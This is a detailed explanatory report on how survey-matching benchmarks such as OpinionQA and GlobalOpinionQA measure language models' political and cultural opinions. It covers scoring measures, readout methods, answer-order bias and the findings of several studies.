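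Averaging such differences over many questions also requires deciding which end of each scale is the left. This is easy for a question about gun control but impossible for one about whether respondents trust their spouse with money. Without this step, a model that leans left on every question can get the same overall score as one that leans left on half and right on the other half.

A model can also score well without ever expressing an opinion that some people hold. Wu and Bodhwani describe a population split (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) across three answers and a model that answers (0.7, 0.3, 0). The total variation distance is only 0.1, and if the answers are ordered, OpinionQA's measure gives the model 0.95. Yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for answers that a model never gives.

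### Why random answering scores well

The uniform model scores 0.9 partly because the public is evenly divided, but OpinionQA's measure is also generous to random answering, which scores at least 0.5 on any question with evenly spaced answers. The score is lowest when the public unanimously chooses one end of the scale. The model's answers are then (N − 1)/2 steps away on average, which gives a score of 0.5. By contrast, a model that always gives the first answer scores 0 if everyone chooses the last.

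A reader who sees a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 may therefore overrate the model. It is more useful to compare the score with what an uninformed guess would get on the same questions. Meister and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as particular groups and report that its option probabilities had an average total variation of 0.550 across their three sets of questions. A uniform distribution averaged 0.363, and lower is better, so giving every option equal probability would have been more accurate on average than using GPT-4's probabilities.

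In *RADIUS* (2026), an uninformed bell-shaped guess consistently beat both uniform and randomly generated distributions on all three distances. The test data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and from Pew polls that also appear in OpinionQA. The example's moderate model is also roughly bell-shaped but loses to the uniform one, so real opinion on those surveys was presumably less polarised than in the example. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's score by making it answer near the middle, without teaching it anything about public opinion.

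Random answering also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose one group divides 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and another divides 80–20. A model that answers at random matches the first group perfectly and misses the second by 30 points, so it seems to represent the first group's opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested 43 models and found that this effect could explain which demographic groups they appeared to resemble. Whatever their training data, the models came closest to the groups whose answers were spread most evenly. A ranking of groups by score therefore needs a uniform baseline for each group, the score that random answering would get, before it can be used as evidence that a chatbot favors one of them.

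Small samples, by contrast, lower a model's score. Because a distance can't be negative, sampling errors in the reference distribution don't cancel out in the average, so even a model that matched the true population exactly would lose points. On a question that divides the population evenly between yes and no, such a model would score about 0.90 on average against a sample of 15 and about 0.98 against a sample of 350, the two sizes that *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts. Small samples may therefore explain part of the apparent failure to represent small groups.

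### Which questions count

Both benchmarks give every question the same weight, so a topic's influence depends on how many questions the pollsters happened to ask about it. OpinionQA has 155 questions on attitudes to gender, 73 on guns, 19 on immigration and 4 on abortion. A chatbot that scored 0 on all four abortion questions and matched the public perfectly on everything else would still average 0.997, though few Americans who care about abortion would call it neutral.

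A developer could average within each topic first and then across topics, but the result depends on how the topics are defined. Santurkar and colleagues sort the questions into 23 broad categories and 40 narrower ones. Abortion is one of the narrow categories, so averaging across those would give it 2.5% of the total. In the broad scheme, abortion accounts for 4 of the 58 healthcare questions, so its share would be about 0.3%, hardly more than it is now.

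Many of the questions aren't political. Pew asked gun owners how many of the guns in their home they keep loaded, and asked other respondents how often they worry about debt or whether "physically strong" describes them. A chatbot has no home, debts or body, so a match on these questions isn't evidence about its politics, but each one counts as much as a question about abortion. Durmus and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, and it put most of them under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". They also caution that these surveys weren't designed to evaluate language models, which limits how far the results measure what they seem to measure.

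### What a poll records

Survey matching treats the poll as the truth about public opinion, but pollsters can get very different answers about the same policy by changing the question. According to the guide *questionnaire design* (2020), Pew asked Americans in January 2003 whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% were in favour and 25% opposed. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% were in favour and 48% opposed.

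Among people who gave either answer, support falls from 73% to 47% when the question mentions casualties. A chatbot that matched the first version's results perfectly would miss the second's by 26 points and would side with the minority. These are different questions, and a good chatbot should answer them differently, but users ask about a war in their own words, and the definition doesn't tell a developer which of Pew's versions to apply. Whether to mention the casualties is also the kind of decision that people accuse biased chatbots of getting wrong.

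Some respondents have no opinion until the interviewer asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument in 1964, using surveys that questioned the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many people changed sides from one interview to the next with no apparent pattern. The answers looked as if part of the public held stable opinions and the rest chose more or less at random.

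Suppose that 40% of people have a real opinion on a question, with 80% of them in favour, and the other 60% answer at random. The poll will show 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62% in favour. A chatbot that matches the poll reproduces the random answers as if they were convictions. The random answers also improve the score of a chatbot that answers at random, because it is only 12 points away from the poll but 30 points away from the people with real opinions. Converse's evidence doesn't prove that everyone who switched answers lacked an opinion, since a vague question can produce unstable answers from someone with settled views. In either case, the poll's distribution is more even than the opinions behind it.

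Other respondents have an opinion but conceal it. GlobalOpinionQA includes questions on whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour natives over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Someone who agrees may not want to say so to an interviewer. If 30% of people agree but a third of them hide it, the poll records 20%, and a chatbot matched to the poll reproduces the error. Interviewing more people wouldn't correct it, because the errors all go in the same direction. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that this problem, known as social desirability bias, has affected the American Trends Panel in the past. It is probably worse in countries where criticising the government is dangerous. A developer might prefer the poll's result anyway, because a public assistant should reflect what people are willing to defend in public, but that would be a new argument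 for matching, and the poll still wouldn't measure what people believe.

Public opinion also changes after a poll is taken. The answers in OpinionQA date from April 2017 to July 2021. Some questions are tied to that period, such as one about restrictions during the coronavirus outbreak and another about changes "since President Trump was elected", which respondents answered before he won again in 2024. If support for a policy has moved by ten points since a 2017 poll, a chatbot that exactly matches the public of 2026 will be scored as more biased than one that matches the public of 2017.

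New polls can fix this, but the developer has to choose between repeating old questions and writing new ones. Pew Research Center repeats many of its questions to track changes in opinion, and advises keeping their wording and position in the questionnaire the same, because either can affect the answers. A developer who follows that advice gets comparable figures over time, but has to keep asking questions written for an earlier debate. New questions would fit the current debate better, but a change in the chatbot's score could then come from a change in the chatbot, public opinion or the wording.

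## Reading an opinion distribution out of a model

To compare a chatbot with a poll, a researcher needs an opinion distribution for the chatbot, and there are four common ways to get one. These methods can give very different results for the same model and questions. In 2024, GPT-4 looked much better than random guessing under one method and much worse under another.

### Four readout methods

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA use option probabilities, which are the next-token probabilities of the answer letters, rescaled to add up to 1. This method needs only one query per question, but companies don't always reveal all the probabilities. When Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested OpenAI's models for *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they could see only the five most probable tokens and had to estimate the probability of any answer letter that wasn't among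 them.

Rescaling also hides refusals, which usually start with a word such as "I" rather than a letter from the list. In the earlier example with 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, the other 0.60 might go to the first word of "I don't take sides on political questions". The chatbot would usually decline to answer, but the readout would still show 75% support for A.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 free-text answers per question without showing the model the survey's options. A second language model then assigned each answer to the closest option or marked it as unusable. The count has the same sampling error as a poll of 100 people.

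This method makes refusals visible, but researchers can still discard them. Grief-Albert and colleagues left out unusable answers, which made up 13% to 21% of the total for the base models they tested. They also dropped the refusals of Pew's human respondents. Discarding a chatbot's refusals has the same effect as rescaling its option probabilities.

Sampled answers depend on the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less varied. If p_i is the original probability of option i, its probability at temperature T is

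p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 turns a 90–10 split into 75–25, and at 0 the model always picks the more probable option. If the public divides 75–25, the same model matches it exactly at a temperature of 2 but misses by 15 points at 1 and 25 points at 0. The order of the options from most to least probable is the same at all three temperatures.

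The third method is to have the model write a sequence of simulated answers in a single response. Meister and colleagues asked for 30 letters in a row, such as ABBBAABDD..., and counted them. Each letter can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can balance the sequence, which it can't do across separate conversations. But 30 letters give only a rough estimate. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by an average total variation distance of 0.115. The model can refuse only by choosing a refusal option, if the survey lists one, or by rejecting the whole task.

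Finally, the researcher can ask the chatbot to state percentages, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This needs no sampling and no access to probabilities. It also removes most reasons for a chatbot to refuse, because one that never says whether it supports abortion can still estimate how many Americans do. A high refusal rate in ordinary conversation would therefore not show up in the stated percentages.

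### The biased coin

Meister and colleagues first compared the methods on a task with a known answer. They told each model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model should give the token "H" a probability of 0.6. The models' option probabilities were far from the right values, even though the prompt contained them. The models came much closer when they wrote sequences of 30 flips or stated percentages. Inaccurate option probabilities on an opinion survey therefore don't show that a model lacks information about public opinion.

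They then asked the models to answer survey questions as particular groups would. The table shows the average total variation distance, where lower is better. Giving every option equal probability scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Option probabilities | Option probabilities, adjusted for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
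| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |

All three models with option probabilities did worse than uniform guessing on that method, mainly because they put most of their probability on one or two options. They did better than uniform guessing on the other two methods. Adjusting the temperature flattened GPT-4's probabilities and cut its error in half, so much of its original error came from concentrating probability on too few options. The adjustment barely helped Llama 3, which suggests that it often put most of its probability on the wrong options.

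Meister and colleagues call the difference between the sequences and the stated percentages the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and measure it as

gap = (error of the sequence / error of the stated percentages) − 1

For GPT-4 this is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%, and for Anthropic's Opus it is about 44%. Some of the gap is sampling error, since a sequence of 30 draws gives an inexact estimate even when the draws come from the right distribution.

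Meister and colleagues conclude that option probabilities underestimate how well models can represent groups, and recommend the other methods. That is good advice for predicting survey results but less helpful for judging neutrality, because a model that states percentages is estimating other people's opinions. The researchers also gave the task to crowd workers, and a worker's estimate of how Republicans answer is not a statement of the worker's own politics. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same two sets of questions.

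### What later models know and what they answer

The models in that comparison are now old, but researchers have found similar gaps in newer ones. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three post-trained open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 66 countries and regions, then compared the models' option probabilities with their stated percentages. For 37% of the questions on average, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the option with the highest probability.

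A chatbot that is scored on its estimate of public opinion can do well even if its own answers don't match public opinion. Suppose 55% of a country's people support a policy. A chatbot that estimates 55% matches the public exactly, but it could still have a 95% chance of opposing the policy when a user asks it to choose.

The stated percentages scored better overall. On OpinionQA's measure, they averaged between 0.843 and 0.875 for the three models, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the option probabilities. They matched the spread of answers better, but they weren't consistently better at identifying the answer that most people in a country had chosen.

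Liu and colleagues had relied on stated percentages themselves in an earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), because Meister and colleagues had found them the most accurate. They now propose a weighted average of the two distributions:

D = w × D_options + (1 − w) × D_stated

They choose the weight w so that the most probable option usually remains the mixture's top answer, while the mixture's spread stays close to that of the stated percentages. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture's top answer matched the most probable option 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. The average total variation distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may be useful for simulating a survey, but a chatbot's users don't receive answers drawn from it, so a good score for the mixture wouldn't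 show that the chatbot was neutral.

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared sampled answers with stated percentages in three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They used 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey and tested the models on the American public and six groups within it. The table again shows average total variation, and uniform guessing scores 0.271.

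| Model pair | Base, sampled | Post-trained, sampled | Base, stated | Post-trained, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

In all three pairs, post-training made the sampled answers much less accurate, but in two of them it made the stated percentages more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger post-trained model from 2026, had the lowest error for stated percentages, at 0.142. This may be partly because Pew collected the data in 2019, so the model's training data could have included reports of the results.

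The base models' sampled answers were only about as accurate as uniform guessing on this measure. They did clearly better on the Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for near misses. The post-trained models gave much more repetitive answers, even at a temperature of 1.5. When the target was the whole American public, they were prompted to "reflect the full range of American opinion", but their answers were still too repetitive. Each answer comes from a separate request that doesn't include the model's other answers, so any variety has to come from random sampling.

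Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training steers a model into a single assistant character, which then has to play every respondent. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes the model's output less varied in general, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. They also couldn't check whether the pattern holds for the most capable models, because developers don't release the base versions.

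Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, looked inside models instead. As a language model processes a question, it computes numbers called activations, layer by layer. According to *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), Jahanparast and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from the activations, in this case the distribution of a group's answers.

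Across 22 demographic groups, the probes' predictions were 52–66% better aligned with human answers than the models' outputs were. The information appeared in the middle layers, and Jahanparast and colleagues trace its loss to the final step, which turns the activations into token probabilities. This supports the idea that models contain more information about public opinion than appears in their answers. However, some of the improvement may come from fitting the probes to data.

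For survey matching, the probes have the same problem as stated percentages. A developer could use them to show that a chatbot internally represents Turkish opinion accurately, even if the chatbot always takes one side when it answers Turkish users.

### The letter A

A more basic weakness of option probabilities is that the letter attached to an answer can matter more than the answer itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey, about personal facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. The models' answers were spread about equally widely from question to question, although the spread of Americans' answers varies a great deal. For example, the population divides almost evenly between men and women, but nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

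To find out why, the researchers put the answers in different orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to content should then choose A as often as any other letter. They define a model's A-bias on a question with k options as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on which sex came first.

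Suppose a model asked about a policy chooses "support" 90% of the time when it is option A and 70% of the time when it is option B. It chooses A in (90 + 30)/2 = 60% of cases, an A-bias of 10 points, and its average support is 80%. Another model chooses A 70% of the time whatever A stands for. It seems to support the policy in one order and oppose it in the other, and its average support is 50%. Averaging the two orders therefore removes the letters' distortion of the first model's preference and shows that the second model has no preference.

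Most base models in the study resembled the second case. After the researchers averaged over the orders, the answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of the model's size. An average of 50–50 could easily be mistaken for the opinion of a divided public, so Wu and Bodhwani warn that a widely spread distribution may reflect real disagreement or only the model's uncertainty.

People have order biases too, and pollsters often vary the order of answers to cancel them out. But people tend to favour answers near the top of a list, whereas the models favoured the letter A even when it appeared elsewhere. Researchers therefore can't count on the two biases partly cancelling when they compare models with people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues similarly found, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, that models' response biases on survey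 questions are generally not like those of people.

### Which groups a random answerer resembles

As the earlier comparison of 50–50 and 80–20 groups showed, a model that answers at random will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and in the census data.

Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, held moderate views, or were Protestant or Catholic. Within the categories of income, ideology and religion, those are the groups whose answers are closest to random. People over 65 and widowed people, two groups that the models represented poorly, are the furthest from random in their categories. Training data may still play some part, but the ranking isn't evidence of that, because random answers would have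 produced much the same ranking.

The argument is weaker for large post-trained models. Their answers varied more from question to question, and models with more than 70 billion parameters matched the census better after post-training. Even so, GPT-4 was closer to the census than to uniform answers on only 6 of the 25 questions. That result matters less because a chatbot has no sex or health insurance, so it has no reason to answer such questions as the population does. On the opinion polls, three large post-trained Llama models didn't fit the pattern before the researchers corrected for answer order.

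Newer post-trained models tend to have the opposite problem, with option probabilities concentrated on too few answers. Liu and colleagues measured the spread of answers with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability falls on one answer and 1 when it is uniform. Human answers averaged 0.75, while the option probabilities of six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 0.32. GPT-4.1's were the most concentrated. These models were clearly not answering at random, but the option letters could still have influenced which answers received the most probability.

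Stated percentages also have the uniform-answer problem. They averaged 0.85 for evenness, which means they were more evenly spread than real opinion. When Liu and colleagues asked the post-trained version of Olmo 3 32B for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match out of 66 countries, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues don't rule out a real similarity, but Mongolians' answers to the survey are nearly uniform, so any evenly spread set of percentages will resemble them. With the mixture of the two distributions, Mongolia ranked tenth.

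The criticism therefore still applies to a researcher who switches from option probabilities to stated percentages. Stated percentages from a strong model do contain information, since Claude Opus 4.6's error was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for uniform guessing. But a ranking of countries or groups still needs to be compared with the uniform baselines described earlier.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

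People rarely ask a chatbot to answer with a single letter. In their test prompts, Liu and colleagues require an answer of exactly one character and warn that longer answers "will not be accepted". A chatbot that would normally explain both sides of an argument has to pick one, and the readout records that forced choice as its opinion.

A model's answers to multiple-choice survey questions may not consistently reflect its free-form responses, according to a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite. Meister and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their work. Liu and colleagues call option probabilities a model's "behaviour", because a model that always picks the most probable token would output the letter of the most probable option. The term is accurate for a multiple-choice test, but a developer can't tell from the probabilities what the chatbot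 will write when a user asks about immigration.

Researchers can ask a model for an opinion without listing any options. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) uses ten prompts of this kind, taken from Röttger and colleagues. In one, a news reporter stops the model on the street and asks what it thinks of a proposition. In others, the model has to write a short opinion piece, a social media post or a contribution to a panel discussion. The prompts leave the form of the answer open but still require the model to take a position. They don't cover users who ask for the arguments about gun control or for help with a letter to a politician.

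Meister and colleagues keep to multiple choice because chatbots often refuse to write at length about controversial subjects, nobody knows exactly how users ask for opinions, and scoring free text is expensive and can introduce its own biases. When Grief-Albert and colleagues checked their scoring model on 200 answers, for example, its classification agreed with a human researcher's 74% of the time. Disagreements that go in both directions may cancel out in the totals, but a scoring model that classified cautious answers as mild support would make every chatbot look more supportive than it was.

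Multiple-choice results are easier to reproduce, but free-text answers are closer to what users see. There is evidence that the two can disagree, which is a good reason to prefer free text for any claim about how a chatbot behaves in conversation, even if the scoring is less precise.

### What to vary and report

The right way to measure a chatbot's opinion distribution depends on which kind of match the developer claims. On the proportional reading, the chatbot's answers should vary as public opinion does, so the researcher has to sample them from separate conversations at the temperature users get. The majority reading requires the same samples, but only the most common answer matters. On the reporting reading, the chatbot tells users how opinion divides, so the researcher should use the percentages it states. Even these have limited accuracy, since an error the size of Claude Opus 4.6's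 average would turn 45% support on a yes-or-no question into about 59% or 31%.

Whichever readout they use, researchers should repeat the test with the answers in a different order whenever the model sees a list. They can shuffle unordered answers, but reversing is better for a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", since shuffling would put the steps out of sequence. They should also vary the labels, the wording of the instructions and the temperature, and publish the result for each version as well as the average. Suppose 60% of the public supports a policy, and a chatbot supports it 70% of the time with the answers in one order and 50% in the other. The average matches the public, but a researcher who tried only one order would report a 10-point bias for or against the policy, depending on the order.

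Studies should report the share of refusals and unusable answers alongside the score, along with the rule for handling them. For option probabilities, the equivalent figure is the total probability the model assigned to the listed letters before rescaling. A distribution based on 95% of a model's probability is much better evidence than one based on 5%, but readers can't see that difference after rescaling.

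Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how often the top stated answer matches the model's most probable option. Comparing both with free text would be even more informative, because it would show whether either one predicts what the chatbot writes. If a chatbot supports a policy 80% of the time in a multiple-choice test but explains both sides in nearly every ordinary conversation, the test result is a poor guide to the opinions its users encounter.

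## What the benchmarks found

The main results of both benchmarks come from the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. This method doesn't show when a model would refuse to answer, and it is the method most sensitive to the letters that label the options. The results are also old, since OpinionQA's nine models date from 2020 to 2022 and the GlobalOpinionQA paper appeared in June 2023.

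### How far the models were from the public

On OpinionQA, all 60 demographic groups were closer in opinion to the American public than any of the nine models was. Santurkar and colleagues scored the groups and the models in the same way, by comparing each with the whole public. They also compared pairs of groups with each other on divisive topics. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

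The comparison with groups is slightly unfair to the models, because each group is part of the public it is compared with. If two halves of the public differed by 20 points on a yes-or-no question, each half would be only 10 points from the public as a whole. But this advantage is smaller for smaller groups, so it can't explain why even small groups such as Mormons did better than every model.

### Which Americans the models resembled

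Santurkar and colleagues then compared each model's default answers with those of each group. The table gives some of the scores for four OpenAI models. Ada and davinci are base models, and the other two are post-trained.

| Respondents | ada | davinci | text-ada-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.702 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
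| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.696 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.709 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.708 |

On a yes-or-no question, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to one percentage point. Text-davinci-003 was therefore about 6 points closer to liberals than to very conservative respondents, while davinci was almost equally close to both.

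This shift toward liberals was only relative. The post-trained text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than davinci did (0.721 compared with 0.774). It scored lower than davinci for every group in the table, but the gap was about 0.11 for very conservative respondents and 0.05 for liberals. The gap was also larger for people with low incomes (about 0.11) than for people with high incomes (0.07).

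The shift didn't appear in every post-trained model. Text-ada-001 was slightly closer to very conservative respondents than to liberals. AI21 Labs' post-trained model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, much like the base models. On ideology and income, the shift comes mainly from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's models resembled were similar to the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a related OpenAI model. Those raters were mostly young and had college degrees. OpenAI hasn't published who rated the answers of its commercial models, so Santurkar and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the resemblance.

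All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Almost none of InstructGPT's raters were over 65, which might explain the result for OpenAI's post-trained models. That can't explain the base models' result, since nobody had rated their answers. A better explanation for those models is that older and widowed people's answers are unusually far from random.

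The group a model matches best also varies by topic. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but closest to conservatives on topics such as religion. For each model, Santurkar and colleagues calculated how often the group it matched best on a topic was also the group it matched best overall. The average across traits such as ideology and income was 57.5% for text-davinci-003, and no model exceeded 62.2%. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Ceron and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that most models favoured particular policies, but didn't find enough evidence of a consistent ideology across policy areas.

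### The collapse onto one answer

Text-davinci-003 scored poorly partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Suppose 60% of the public supports a policy. A model that puts 99% of its probability on support agrees with the majority but scores only 0.61, while a model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.9 despite favoring neither side.

When a model is this certain, its score on a yes-or-no question is roughly the share of people who chose the same answer. If every OpinionQA question were yes-or-no, text-davinci-003's scores would mean that about 72% of liberals and 66% of very conservative respondents agreed with it on an average question. But many questions have more than two options, and answers close to the model's earn partial credit, so exact agreement was probably lower.

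Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution of answers until the most common answer dominated, to separate the model's certainty from its choice of answers. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 seemed to converge on the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates, giving their most common answers without reproducing the disagreement among them.

The model's certainty is a clear failure under the proportional reading of survey matching. It is acceptable under the majority reading, which depends on how often the model chooses the whole public's most common answer. OpinionQA's score doesn't measure this, because a model that confidently chooses the majority answer can score worse than random guessing.

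A similar problem is that newer post-trained models gave Grief-Albert and colleagues repetitive answers. Measured by pairs of adjacent words, these answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were.

### Why the smallest model scored highest

Ada was the smallest of the nine models, with 350 million parameters, while the largest had 178 billion. Yet ada had the highest score for all five ideological groups and all five income groups. Among moderates, it scored 0.822, compared with 0.792 for the much larger davinci.

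Ada may have scored well because it answered more or less at random, not because it had learned much about American opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models tend to do this, and random answers score well on OpinionQA's measure.

Two other results from OpinionQA fit this explanation. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models which group to answer as, the other models generally improved but Ada did not, which suggests that it made little use of the information. Ada also had the highest consistency across topics, at 62.2%. A model that answered at random could also have high consistency if the same groups were the most evenly divided on most topics.

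These results don't prove that ada was guessing, but comparing it with a uniform baseline for the same questions would test that directly. Either way, a developer who chose the model with the best score would have chosen the smallest one available.

Text-ada-001, ada's post-trained counterpart, scored only 0.706 among moderates. If ada was guessing, the large drop from its score doesn't show that post-training made the model resemble moderates less. Post-training would have replaced random answers with definite ones, which OpinionQA's measure penalises heavily when people disagree.

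### Countries and the effect of human feedback

Durmus and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA to test one Anthropic model, which the company had post-trained using human ratings and a written set of principles. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because most of the training text and human feedback was in English. Some of the written principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives outside the United States, but they evidently weren't enough to change the pattern.

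Even the countries whose answers were closest to the model's could differ widely from it on a particular question. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3%. About 31% of Americans and about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable".

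The model's written response gave the same option and added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgements. GlobalOpinionQA therefore counts this answer as a moral position, although it looks more like a refusal to take one.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This seems to contradict OpinionQA, where some post-trained models resembled different groups than the base models did.

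But Santurkar and colleagues compared separate models from two companies, while Durmus and colleagues compared one company's model after different amounts of training. Anthropic's raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, unlike InstructGPT's raters, who were young and highly educated. A model can also stay closest to the same countries even if its similarity to every country falls. The two benchmarks suggest that the effect of human feedback depends on who provides it and how a company uses it.

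### The default answers of newer models

Several later studies also examine default answers, but they measure how far a model leans left or right instead of its distance from a population. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested 20 chat models in four ways. He compared their language with that of congressional Democrats and Republicans, classified their policy recommendations, measured their sentiment toward public figures and gave them political orientation tests. The combined results put every chat model left of centre. Base models leaned left more mildly, although Rozado warns that this may be because their answers are often incoherent. Ada posed a similar problem, since noisy answers can look moderate.

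Other methods give broadly similar results. Weeber and colleagues analysed six models, which leaned left on most policy issues but took both left-wing and right-wing positions on law and order. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.81, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the lean to the right wasn't statistically significant.

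These studies measure which way a chatbot leans, which OpinionQA's score does not. But they can't replace that score, because zero on their scales isn't necessarily the average position of any population.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used OpinionQA to check the effects of further training. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 200 questions and answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Even answers written to be balanced moved it somewhat to the right. A benchmark result for a model may therefore not apply to a product that another company has built by training that model further.

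Newer chatbots may also decline to take sides much more often. The models in OpinionQA rarely refused to answer, with rates as low as 1–2%. *MillStone* (2025), a test of models' positions on controversial issues, lists 19 issues on which more than 30% of Claude Opus 4's answers counted as "other" instead of taking a side. The formats differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but OpinionQA's practice of dropping refusals could matter much more for a chatbot like Claude Opus 4.

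### How well models predict the public

Other researchers have tested whether models can predict how people answer, which is the ability that the reporting reading requires. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, even the "no steering" condition measures the model's predictions rather than its default answers, because the researchers prompted the model for percentages based on its "understanding of how humans may respond".

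The researchers compared these predictions with how people in 66 countries and regions answered 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had the highest average score on OpinionQA's measure, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed, scored higher for the United States (0.897) than for China (0.817). Its score for Egypt was 0.786.

The ranking resembles that of GlobalOpinionQA, where the Anthropic model's own answers were closest to those of Americans and people in similar countries. But DeepSeek-R1 was asked about humans in general, not for its own answers, and it described people who were rather like Americans.

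The study also includes a baseline, the average of human answers across countries. DeepSeek-R1's answers were closer than this average to those of the United States and a few other countries, but further from those of most. Three of the models, including DeepSeek-V3, weren't closer than the average for any country. A score above 0.8 can therefore be worse than the score from giving the worldwide average for every country.

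*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested predictions of Americans' answers to 84 policy questions. The real answers came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 adults. Gong and colleagues divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each group and question, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to answer 20 times as a member of the group. They also asked it to estimate directly what percentage of the group gave each answer.

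The stated percentages were closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals' answers in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. The simulated individuals often gave the same answer all 20 times, which was accurate only when nearly everyone in the group agreed. The stated percentages made opinion look slightly more divided than it was, but this error was much smaller.

Prediction errors were also larger for conservative groups than for moderates, by about a sixth of the average error. The survey results came out several months before the model's training cutoff, so some of its accuracy could come from training on them.

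Current models have done well when given more information to start with. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a question and asked how a group had answered. The average total variation distance between predicted and actual answers was about 0.06. With a few examples in the prompt, the models correctly predicted the direction in which a group differed from the country 81–83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right.

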